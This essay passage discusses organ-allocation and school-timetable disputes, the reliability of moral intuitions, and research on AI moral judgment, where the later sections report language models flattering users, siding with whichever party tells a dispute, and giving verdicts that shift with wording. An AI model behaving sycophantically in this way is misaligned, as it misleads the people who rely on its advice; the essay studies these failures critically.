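In the spring of 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was in a Philadelphia hospital waiting for new lungs. She had been on the children's list for 18 months, and her doctors expected her to die within weeks, as Pediatrics Nationwide's *The End of “Under 12″* (2014) recounts. The national transplant network ranked patients aged 12 and over by a score based on how urgently they needed lungs and how likely they were to survive with them. Younger children, who were not ranked this way, had priority for lungs from young donors but came behind older patients for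 adult lungs, however ill the children were.

Sarah's parents sued, arguing that the network should go by medical need rather than age. A federal court ordered it to consider her alongside older patients. The network gave her a second database record with a false birthday so that its system would treat her as a 12-year-old (ABC News, *Girl Prompts Organ Transplant Policy Review*). Days later, its executive committee voted to keep the rule but let doctors request exceptions from a national review board (Lupkin, 2013, *Girl Prompts Small Change to Organ Transplant Policy*). Surgeons then gave Sarah adult lungs cut down to fit her. Those lungs failed, and she received a second set. Five years later, she was 16 and doing well.

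There was a good case for an exception. Age is only a rough guide to whether a donor's lungs will fit, and UNOS's *Proposal for Adolescent Classification Exception for Pediatric Lung Candidates* (2014) accepts that some young children are large enough for lungs from donors aged 12 and over. The objection was therefore based on a fact that the rule ignored, and it required no new value, since the network already ranked older patients by need. The court order let Sarah compete for lungs but did not guarantee her any.

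But 20 children under 12 were waiting for lungs in May 2013, and the rule applied to all of them, so this was not a broken-leg case, which involves a rare fact. The problem was the rule itself, and the remedy had to be open to every child in the same position. The network partly achieved this by creating a procedure for exceptions.

Being identified still helped Sarah. Henderson and Chevinsky (2014) note in *Medical Ethics and the Media* that her story filled the national news, and the network called its emergency meeting only after her parents had drawn attention to the rule. Donor lungs are scarce, so any pair that went to her was unavailable to another patient, whose name the public never learned. Courthouse News reported that it was unclear at the time whether she was the sickest patient on her region's adult list or whether the donor had designated the lungs for her. Without knowing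 that, we can't tell whether someone with a stronger claim was passed over.

The exception seems to have helped very few other children. At least 11 besides Sarah sought it in the first year, and NBC News' *Lung Transplant Rule That Saved Sarah is Final* gives the outcomes for 12 patients, including her. Seven had transplants, three died waiting and two came off the list. Five of the seven received lungs from young children. East Idaho News' *How Many Children Benefited from Lung Transplant Rule Tweak?* points out that the exception made no difference to such patients, because they already had priority for those lungs. So at most two patients owed their transplants to the exception: Sarah and one who received an adolescent's lungs.

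The network's own documents describe the exception as continuing, although some accounts say that the network abolished the under-12 rule in 2014. A committee then reviewed lung allocation more thoroughly and, in OPTN's *Modify Pediatric Lung Policy*, proposed sharing children's donor lungs over wider areas to give all patients under 18 a better chance. If most young patients receive lungs from young donors, this reform may do more for them than the exception did. But the network might not have reviewed the policy so soon without the lawsuit.

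### Boston's school timetable

The Boston case is harder to classify. The school district asked a team from MIT to plan bus routes and school hours together. The district wanted teenagers to start later, because research suggests they learn better with more sleep. It also wanted more young children to finish before 4 p.m., and gave priority to medically fragile students. Many elementary schools had to start earlier to keep bus costs down.

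The resulting timetable changed the hours of 105 of the city's 125 schools. The share of older students starting at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from 27 percent to over 94 percent, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15, and Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times* reports that many families faced a start two hours earlier.

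Hundreds of parents packed a meeting in December 2017 to protest the new school start times. One father says in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* that a 2 o'clock dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. Other parents expected to pay more for after-school care, and the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, warned that the changes would disproportionately harm families of color. On December 22 the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. He wrote that it would have disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

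The district had consulted about 10,000 students, relatives and staff beforehand. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), it had not properly shown families how their own hours might change. The protest gave planners information they lacked about parents' jobs and childcare. It also raised a question about values, because even with perfect information about every family, the district would have had to decide how much trouble for the parents of a seven-year-old is worth an extra hour of sleep for a teenager.

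Families with young children gained most from the withdrawal, since they kept hours they had already arranged their lives around. Roughly two-thirds of the older students lost out, because they would have moved to a start at 8 a.m. or later. Young children who got out after 4 p.m. also lost, and the district gave up savings it had planned to spend on classrooms. Chang said the old hours still contained "institutional inequities". He and the NAACP could both be right, because a new timetable can remove one unfair burden and create another.

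The size of the protest is poor evidence about which timetable was better overall. Parents could see what they would lose, while teenagers had never had the extra sleep and may not have missed it. If Boston had always used the MIT timetable and a computer had recommended the old one, the meeting might have been full of parents asking why teenagers had to get up so early. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, told K-12 Dive that it is hard to see the big picture when your own children are worse off. That is true, but a planner looking at citywide totals can just as easily miss that a mother can't go back to work.

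Withdrawing the whole timetable was a crude response to both the information and the disagreement about values. The district kept using the team's program for bus routes, which had already cut its fleet by 7 percent, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. It could also have asked the team for the best timetable that changed no elementary school's start time by more than, say, 45 minutes. Parents and officials would then have known how many teenagers could still start later, and could have debated whether that justified the changes for elementary schools.

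## How far can moral intuitions be trusted?

The dismay of Oregon's commissioners was worth taking seriously, because the data behind their first list turned out to be poor. But the fund's board might feel just as strongly because of a photograph, so it needs to judge intuitions by something other than their strength.

### Practice and feedback

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

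In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein used these nurses to explain when intuition is a skill. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the failures of intuition and Klein its successes, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues to what is going on, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. The nurses met both conditions, but a stock trader doesn't meet the first, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

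Everyday dealings among people who know each other often meet both conditions too. Most adults have seen many broken promises, unfair divisions and petty cruelties, and what followed from them. A child who cheats at games soon finds that nobody wants to play with her. People learn from such feedback what hurts others and destroys trust, which isn't quite the same as learning what is wrong. But hardly anyone denies that hurt and broken trust matter morally, so skill at spotting them is valuable.

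People have almost nothing to learn from on other moral questions. Nobody has practice choosing between five deaths and 2,000. A parent can't learn from experience how much worse a 1-in-1,000 risk to a child is than a 1-in-10,000 risk, because she would have to raise thousands of children to notice the difference. Someone whose decision affects people three centuries from now will never find out how it went. Someone who feels certain that crabs can't suffer has never had a chance to find out if she is wrong.

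Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Prejudice can work similarly. An employer who is sure that people from a certain village are dishonest may pay them badly and search their bags. If this treatment leads some of them to steal from him, he will think he was right about them.

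Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. The same is probably true of moral judgment. The board members know from long experience how people are affected when somebody they relied on breaks a promise, so their unease about the director's letter to the five families deserves some respect. But they have no comparable experience of weighing a promise against 2,000 lives, and their feeling about it may be just as vivid. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people often feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

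### Debunking arguments

Philosophers have raised a more radical doubt, usually with a pair of imaginary cases called the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man, although both acts kill one person and save five.

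Peter Singer argued in his 2005 paper *Ethics and Intuitions* that evolution explains the difference. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close range, by hitting, strangling or pushing. Humans therefore evolved a strong aversion to that kind of violence, but not to killing someone by moving a switch, which became possible only recently. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing is ancient or modern, so we should disregard the aversion when we compare the two cases.

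In a related argument from 2014, the psychologist Joshua Greene compared the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are our gut reactions, shaped by genes, culture and personal experience, and they work well in familiar situations. Greene thinks it would be a miracle if they also worked well on problems that neither we nor our ancestors had faced. For those problems, he argues, we should switch to manual mode and reason about the consequences.

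Arguments like these, called debunking arguments, try to show that we would have a certain intuition whether or not it was true, so having it is no evidence that it is true. The board's feeling about the five children is an obvious target. Our ancestors could often help a sick child in front of them, but they could never save 2,000 strangers by moving money. Evolution would therefore have given us a powerful reaction to the child and almost none to the strangers, even if the strangers' lives mattered just as much.

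The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that biology can't show which features of a case are morally irrelevant. Singer has to assume that physical closeness doesn't matter, which is a moral judgment his opponents don't share. Berker concluded that such arguments depend on moral intuitions rather than on neuroscience.

Debunking arguments also risk discrediting too many beliefs. Evolution can explain why we think that pain is bad and that children's lives matter. If an evolutionary explanation were enough to discredit a belief, the board would have no reason to save the 2,000 either. Singer replies that natural selection favors care for relatives and allies, so an impartial concern for strangers must have come from reasoning. But a reputation for kindness to strangers can also be useful, so evolution may explain impartial concern too.

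A more modest version of the argument survives these objections. It involves checking whether the feeling changes with something that both sides agree is relevant. Nearly everyone in the fund dispute accepts that the number of deaths matters to some extent, so the members could consider how they would feel if malaria prevention would save 20 people, or 20,000, instead of 2,000. If the feeling is the same in all three cases, it may still be a sign that the five children have some special claim. But it is no evidence that the claim is strong enough to outweigh 2,000 lives, because the members would feel the same even if the claim were weaker than that.

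### Testing philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed judgments by about the same amount in every group. If training improved moral intuitions, the philosophers should have been less swayed by an irrelevant detail like order.

The philosophers may have answered too quickly, or had no special knowledge of these cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested these explanations in a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other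 ways of describing the case.

Participants rated trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the trolley averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first, and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came after a case in which someone had to push or drop a person into the trolley's path. Ratings of pushing or dropping the person hardly changed, averaging 5.5 when that case came first and 5.2 when it came second.

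Another question tested the effect of wording. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One program will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Other participants read about the same programs described by deaths, so "200 people will be saved" became "600 people will die". A similar pair of questions concerned a nuclear accident. The table shows how many participants chose the gamble in the first question of this kind that they saw.

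| Group | Wording about people saved | Wording about people dying |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32 percent | 79 percent |
| Other academics | 43 percent | 83 percent |

Neither the delay nor the instructions to reflect made these effects smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who specialized in ethics, called themselves experts on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion. These subgroups were fairly small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of expertise, but probably not a large one.

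Some researchers think the two wordings differ slightly in meaning. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe program more attractive. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the wording should then have had the same effect in both questions. Instead, answers to the second question moved toward those that people gave under the opposite wording, which suggests that the first question was still influencing them.

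More recent work is slightly more favorable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man can save five swimmers by luring a shark toward a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended significantly on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, and philosophers' answers didn't. But the wording of the disease problem still affected philosophers' answers, and the difference between the groups across all five cases could have been due to chance.

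The fund's board shouldn't expect to do better than the philosophers. "The drug will save four children" and "choosing the drug will leave 1,996 more people dead" describe the same decision, but its members may react quite differently depending on which they read first.

### How many judgments change?

Framing effects are changes in judgment caused by the wording or order of cases. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, argues that most of these effects, though real, leave most judgments unchanged. In one experiment she reviews, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling. Participants read versions in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88 percent thought it was worse to deceive the friend than the stranger. When the friend came first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton subtracts one figure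 from the other and infers that the order determined 22 percent of the judgments and left 78 percent unchanged. Across the studies she reviews, an average of about 80 percent of judgments were unchanged.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between two groups can't show how many individuals would have changed their minds. Suppose switching the order would make 30 people in 100 change from "worse" to "not worse" and another 8 change the other way. The two groups would differ by only 22 points, although 38 people in 100 would have changed. A 22-point difference therefore shows only that at most 78 percent were unaffected. To avoid this problem, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, gave the same people more than one version. They concluded that their results strengthened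 the case against some moral judgments.

McDonald and colleagues also pooled 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, on the effect of describing moral choices in positive or negative terms. The average effect was half a standard deviation, and it fell to 0.22 after they allowed for the tendency of journals to publish striking results. An effect of 0.22 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, and answers followed a bell curve, the person who read the positive wording would lean further toward the expected answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the wording had no effect.

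So the wording of a question usually shifts moral judgments only slightly, and the disease problem is an extreme case. Demaree-Cotton suspects that ordinary moral convictions are even more stable, because most experiments use strange dilemmas on which people have no firm view. No rewording would make torturing a child seem acceptable. But rewording may weaken a verdict without changing it. Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing effects remain a problem for moral philosophy even if they leave most verdicts unchanged.

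A moral intuition can be stable without being accurate. The judgment against pushing the man is among the most stable of the trolley judgments, yet it is the one Singer wants to explain away.

### Judging the robot or its programmers

It isn't always obvious whether a detail is irrelevant. Some of the experiments that Demaree-Cotton reviews changed the person acting from "John" to "you", and she doubts that this changes only the wording. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, raise the same difficulty for judgments about AI. They told 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it toward one, and had each participant judge one of four agents.

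| Who was being judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1 percent | 73.1 percent |
| A repair robot | 71.1 percent | 78.7 percent |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8 percent | 68.3 percent |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9 percent | 65.3 percent |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally. They were less willing to say that the engineers should program the robot to divert the train than that the robot should divert it, and this difference was statistically significant. The difference in whether they thought these actions were permissible was of borderline significance, as were the differences between the engineers and the repairman on both questions.

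There may be a good reason to judge engineers differently, since they have plenty of time to think and are writing a rule for every future accident instead of responding to one. The drop between the second and third rows is harder to justify, because the robot does exactly the same thing in both. Every robot has been programmed by somebody, so participants should have learned very little from the extra detail.

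The fund's board may be reacting to a similar detail. When participants explained their answers, some objected to a robot making life-or-death decisions at all. A board member with that objection might accept the treasurer's recommendation to pay for malaria prevention but recoil if an AI recommended the same thing. Her reaction would be about who should decide, not evidence that malaria prevention is the wrong choice. She can test whether this is the reason by imagining that the treasurer made the recommendation.

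### Why not reject all intuitions?

Intuitions can go wrong in many ways, but we can't avoid relying on them by following a theory, because moral theories depend on intuitions too. A utilitarian who favors the 2,000 relies on the ideas that death is bad, that more deaths are worse than fewer, and that nobody's life counts for more than anyone else's. If we ask her why she accepts these ideas, she will sooner or later have to say that they just seem true. Someone who rejected every intuition would have no reason to prefer utilitarianism to a theory that required maximizing suffering.

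Michael Huemer argues in his 2005 book *Ethical Intuitionism* that there is nothing improper about trusting moral intuitions. If something seems true to a person, she has some reason to believe it until she finds a reason to doubt it. We treat our eyesight the same way, since we can't check our senses without using them. Huemer's examples of basic moral truths include the claim that enjoyment is better than suffering.

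On his view, the board's feeling has some initial weight, but so does the opposing thought that all 2,005 people matter equally, and to the same degree. Evidence that a photograph or the order of the proposals produced the feeling is also a reason to doubt it on this view. The comparison with eyesight has limits because we can't check moral intuitions independently, as we can when we see a chair or the weather.

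Peter Railton defends intuitions by looking at how people acquire them. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he argues that neuroscience increasingly supports a view of the emotional system as flexible and continually learning from experience, whereas critics often describe gut reactions as crude reflexes. If he is right, an intuition could contain more knowledge than a person can put into words, as the nurses' hunches did.

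Railton applied this idea to the trolley problem, according to Bioethics Today's *In Defense of Intuition*. He asked people to imagine that a friend had acted in each case and say whether they would trust the friend more or less afterwards. Their trust stayed about the same if the friend diverted the trolley and fell if he pushed the man off the bridge. But in another case, set on a bus, their trust rose if the friend pushed someone. A simple reflex against pushing can't explain that. People may have been picturing what sort of person would act that way.

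If Railton is right, the intuition against pushing is partly a skilled judgment of character. That makes it more respectable, but it may be a judgment about the person who pushes rather than about whether pushing is right. A person who could calmly push a stranger off a bridge might be a dangerous friend even if pushing was the right thing to do. Similarly, the board members may feel that only a cold person could turn away five dying children. They could be right about most people who would do so and still be wrong about where the money should go.

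A learning system's reliability also depends on the quality of what it learns from. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that sophisticated learning produces our intuitions, but argues that philosophers who appeal to an intuition must still give reasons to trust it.

Reflective equilibrium is a way to use moral intuitions without accepting all of them. We adjust our principles and judgments until they fit together, and when a principle and a judgment conflict, we give up whichever we have less reason to keep. John Rawls, who named the method, started from "considered judgments", the ones we make when we are calm, informed and have nothing to gain.

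Suppose the board starts with the principle of always saving the most lives. A member points out that this would allow a surgeon to kill one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Everyone is certain that this would be wrong, however she describes it, so the board changes the principle to saving the most lives without killing anyone. Under the new principle, the board would still choose malaria prevention, since neither of the fund's options involves killing. The members now have to decide whether their feeling about the five children is as firm as their judgment about the surgeon. If it is, they should change the principle again, but if it fades when they cover up the photograph, they should keep the principle and disregard the feeling.

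People using this method can therefore consider evidence about where intuitions come from, but someone who starts with bad moral convictions may reason carefully and still end up with a bad moral system.

### Slaveholders and Huckleberry Finn

Many people who lived among slaves felt that slavery was natural. Others have felt sure that people of a different religion or race were unclean, and have persecuted them. Sometimes a moral theory has been a better guide than intuition. In about 1785 the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing homosexuality. He found no harm in it that would justify the penalties, which he thought rested largely on disgust.

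Intuitions have also kept people from acting on bad theories. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is theft, as his society has taught him. He decides to turn Jim in but can't do it. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* argues that Huck is responding to real moral reasons, even though he couldn't state them as a principle, because he experiences Jim's situation as directing him to help.

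In 1974, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett compared the fictional Huck Finn with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the Nazi SS. Himmler recognized that mass murder could horrify his men, but he treated their horror as a weakness to overcome for the sake of what he considered a higher duty. Anyone who had trusted that horror over the supposed duty would have acted better.

We can't calculate a success rate for moral intuitions from this history, because we judge it by our own moral views, which may contain mistakes that our descendants will find obvious, and because we tend to remember the dramatic cases. Theorists such as Aristotle also defended slavery, so its acceptance wasn't simply a failure of intuition.

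Huck Finn had spent weeks on a raft with Jim and knew him as a friend, so he was well placed to see what slavery would do to Jim. Slaveholders often knew their slaves too, but they profited from not seeing the harm. Knowing the people affected is therefore not enough to make someone's moral intuitions trustworthy if that person has a strong interest in one answer.

The five children's suffering deserves the sympathy Huck felt for Jim. But the history gives the board no reason to let the five outweigh the 2,000, whose suffering would move the members just as much if they could see it.

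### Signs that an intuition is evidence

To find out whether its feeling deserves any weight, the board could write two versions of the decision. One would describe lives saved and the other deaths, the proposals would appear in opposite orders, and only one version would include the photograph. Each member should read only one version, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the first description a person reads affects her response to the next. A board of ten is too small to detect a modest effect, so asking some outsiders as well would help.

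The members should also wait. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 15-second wait did not help, but a week would give a passing mood time to fade. Nobody should put too much faith in a particular waiting period, though, because researchers have paid relatively little attention to whether moral judgments last, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) observe in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*

An intuition has more weight if other people reach it independently. The members should record their own reactions before any discussion, and they should also ask people whose lives are unlike their own, including parents in districts with malaria. If these people agree, the feeling is less likely to come from one boardroom's habits. Their agreement does not answer Singer's argument, because evolution could have given everyone the same bias.

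Disgust is a reason to be suspicious of an intuition, especially disgust at the people a decision affects. If the AI had recommended clean needles for people who inject drugs, and the members recoiled, they should ask whether they would feel the same about an equally effective program for people they found more appealing. Disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell in the room, is much less dangerous, since McDonald and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found its effects to be weaker than many psychologists claim.

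In the actual case, self-interest is more likely to distort the members' judgment. To test for it, each member can imagine that the vote will stay secret and that no reporter will ever hear of either proposal. If she no longer favors the drug, she was probably afraid of blame. If she still favors it, she can at least rule out that fear, but her feeling is better evidence that the fund has some obligation to the children than that this obligation outweighs the one it has to the 2,000.

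## How sound are AI value judgments, and do people notice the bad ones?

The AI's recommendation needs the same scrutiny as the board's reaction to it. Board members with unreliable intuitions could still be a useful check on the AI, but only if they notice its bad judgments and don't share the mistakes behind them.

### Text, ratings and principles

Language models learn to predict text that contains a lot of moral opinion, from sermons and court judgments to advice columns and online quarrels. Models tend to reproduce the patterns that occur most often in that text, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) explain in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. They are therefore more likely to repeat a common moral opinion than a rare one, even if the rare one is better.

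*Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), outlines how developers usually train a model using people's ratings of answers. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Most of these ratings record what people liked at the time, not what they thought of the advice a year later. People often like being told they are right, so this training can encourage sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy.

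A developer's written principles, sometimes called a constitution, shape the model too, because developers often generate training examples from them. The AI's preference for 2,000 lives over four might come from such a principle, from raters who liked impartial answers, or from essays about effective charity. The board can't find out which by asking the AI, because the same training would shape its explanation.

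### Advice that people rate highly

In an experiment by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students. The experiment used only ten pairs of evaluations. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent superiority to its writing style.

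*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a much stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters considered GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and saw no significant difference in nuance.

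That is an impressive result for a model that is now old, but it measures what the raters thought of the advice. Raters who share a prejudice will give high scores to advice that appeals to it. In Huckleberry Finn's town, a well-written case for returning Jim to his owner would probably have beaten a clumsy case for helping him escape. The ratings do show that a bad recommendation from a current model is unlikely to sound stupid, so the board can't rely on the quality of the writing to spot one.

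### Does the answer mention what matters?

Chiu and colleagues tried to measure moral reasoning more directly with MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 dilemmas published in 2025. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis should meet, usually 10 to 30. Another model then checks whether the tested model's answer meets each one.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) report that 13 models averaged 71 out of 100 on MoReBench. GPT-5.4 scored 70 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73. Zhu and Lazar think the scoring criteria are partly to blame. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should cover what most good answers would include, but 44 percent of the criteria did not. Some combined several demands, so an answer could make the right moral point and still fail. With those criteria rewritten, the average rose to 89.

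Zhu and Lazar also asked the models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done. Lists by three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had included. This is good evidence that models can identify morally relevant considerations.

The higher scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 proposed the new wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, and looser criteria are easier to meet even if they are no fairer. On the rewritten test, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so scores now barely separate the models. We also don't know what a good human analysis would score, because the philosophers wrote criteria but no answers.

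Mentioning a consideration is also easier than giving it the right weight. An analysis of the fund's choice could discuss the 2,000 people, the five children and the director's promise, meet every criterion, and still reach the wrong verdict. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis.

The board can still ask the AI for a third option or for considerations the board has missed. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 89 out of 100 and people averaged 74 on criteria drawn from three kinds of moral theory, with the largest gap on practical wisdom. For the fund, a third option might be to find another donor for the drug, so that the board wouldn't have to choose between the five and the 2,000.

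### Differences from human judgment

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave three OpenAI models 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, repeating each at least 25 times. The models were generally much more willing than people to sacrifice some lives to save more.

The researchers then told the models which moral approach to take. GPT-4 largely ignored an instruction to decide by duties, such as a duty never to trade one life for others. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance duties against consequences when told to. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer but often refused to decide. These models are now outdated, but the fund can repeat the experiment. If the board tells its AI to give the five children priority and the reasoning doesn't change at all, the AI may be ignoring the instruction.

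*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When helping more people meant breaking a moral rule, the models showed a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting, known as omission bias.

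Models seemed unusually likely to endorse sacrificing people in one study and unusually likely to favor inaction in the other, perhaps because the dilemmas and most of the models were different. Either way, a model's answers to trolley problems are a poor guide to what it will recommend about a grant.

High agreement with people can also hide large differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older models with 940 people who judged 60 situations. The models' ratings were highly correlated with people's, yet clearly different in 52 of the 60 situations. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high still shows which days are warmer, even though every reading is wrong. For the fund, an AI that correctly ranks a broken promise as worse than a late reply may still be badly wrong about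 how many lives would justify breaking a promise.

Given these differences, an AI's verdict shouldn't be treated as a summary of what people think. The models may still have been right, since most people may be wrong about a dilemma.

### Verdicts that change with the question

Inconsistency is a clearer fault in an AI's verdicts. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most models tended to answer "no" to moral questions, even when the question was reworded so that "no" supported the opposite act. People did not have this bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The researchers suspect the models' bias comes from the later stages of training. According to 404 Media, they also warn that the intuitions of ordinary people and developers can be a bad guide for moral AI.

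The labels on the options should matter even less, but Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when those labels were "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

These problems persisted in mid-2026. For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and collected 1.35 million answers. He compared questions such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" on a scale where 0 means that changing the question did not change the verdict, and −1 means that the model always answered "no" to both.

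With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 when "yes" was printed before "no", so it must have answered "no" to each question at least 91 percent of the time. Most of this came from a bias toward the word "no", and the rest from a bias toward the option printed last. Letting the model reason first brought the score to about −0.21.

GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08 on the same comparison, so it looked almost unbiased. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order, the model strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed. This tendency measured 0.42 out of a maximum of 1 at the lowest reasoning setting and fell to 0.22 with more reasoning. The newest models weren't consistently the least biased, although Claude Opus 5 showed little bias of any kind at its highest reasoning setting.

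Huang also found that wording mattered most when a model was close to undecided. He avoided much of the problem by letting models state their decisions in their own words and having a separate model record which option they chose. Two recording models from different companies agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers. The fund should therefore ask its AI what to do and why, rather than asking questions like "Should we reject the drug? Answer yes or no."

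Changes in the story can matter more than changes in the answer format. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts were fairly stable under superficial changes but highly sensitive to the story's point of view. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. A sad anecdote in one of the proposals might influence the AI much as the photograph influences the board.

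The board may never see any of this if an employee asks the AI and passes on the answer. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that an analyst's choice of words can determine what a committee is told without anyone noticing.

### Which mistakes would a person notice?

A board member's unease is most useful when the AI lacks context, such as the director's letter to the five families. She may also notice that the AI has given opposite verdicts on two similar grants, if she sees both.

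Flattery is harder to notice, at least for the person who receives it. Suppose two business partners quarrel over money and each asks a model who was wrong. If the model sides with each partner when that partner tells the story, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) calls this moral sycophancy. The model it describes did this in 45.3 percent of cases. Training the model to argue about moral questions, with its own judgments as the reward, cut its share of indirect answers from 25.5 to 6.2 percent. But it still sided with both tellers in 44 percent of cases, and it became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing. After this training, each partner would get a firmer answer, and neither would feel that anything was wrong.

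The fund's AI disagrees with the board, so it presumably isn't flattering the members, but it may still be siding with whoever wrote the request. The board can check by having one person describe the choice as the children's doctor would and another as the head of the malaria program would. If the AI recommends whatever each writer seems to want, its recommendation isn't evidence for either side.

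Some mistakes won't make the board members uneasy, because the model learned them from similar people. *A moral Turing test* reports that two early versions of GPT-3.5 judged personal harm, as in the footbridge case, differently from impersonal harm, as in the switch case, just as people do. If Singer is right that people are mistaken to do this, the models copied their mistake. A model that learned from writers who hardly ever considered the suffering of crabs may also ignore it when planning a restaurant's menu, and an owner who has never considered it won't object.

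When an AI and a person tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI and a board member each make the same 100 choices between two options and each get 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we should expect both to be right in 64 cases and both wrong in 4, so when they agree they are right 94 percent of the time. If instead 12 of their 20 mistakes fall on the same cases, both are right in 72 cases and both wrong in 12, so when they agree they are right only 86 percent of the time.

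### Deferring to advice that seems good enough

After reading an AI's advice, people may miss mistakes that they could otherwise have noticed. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on this. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online. Participants rated what he should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

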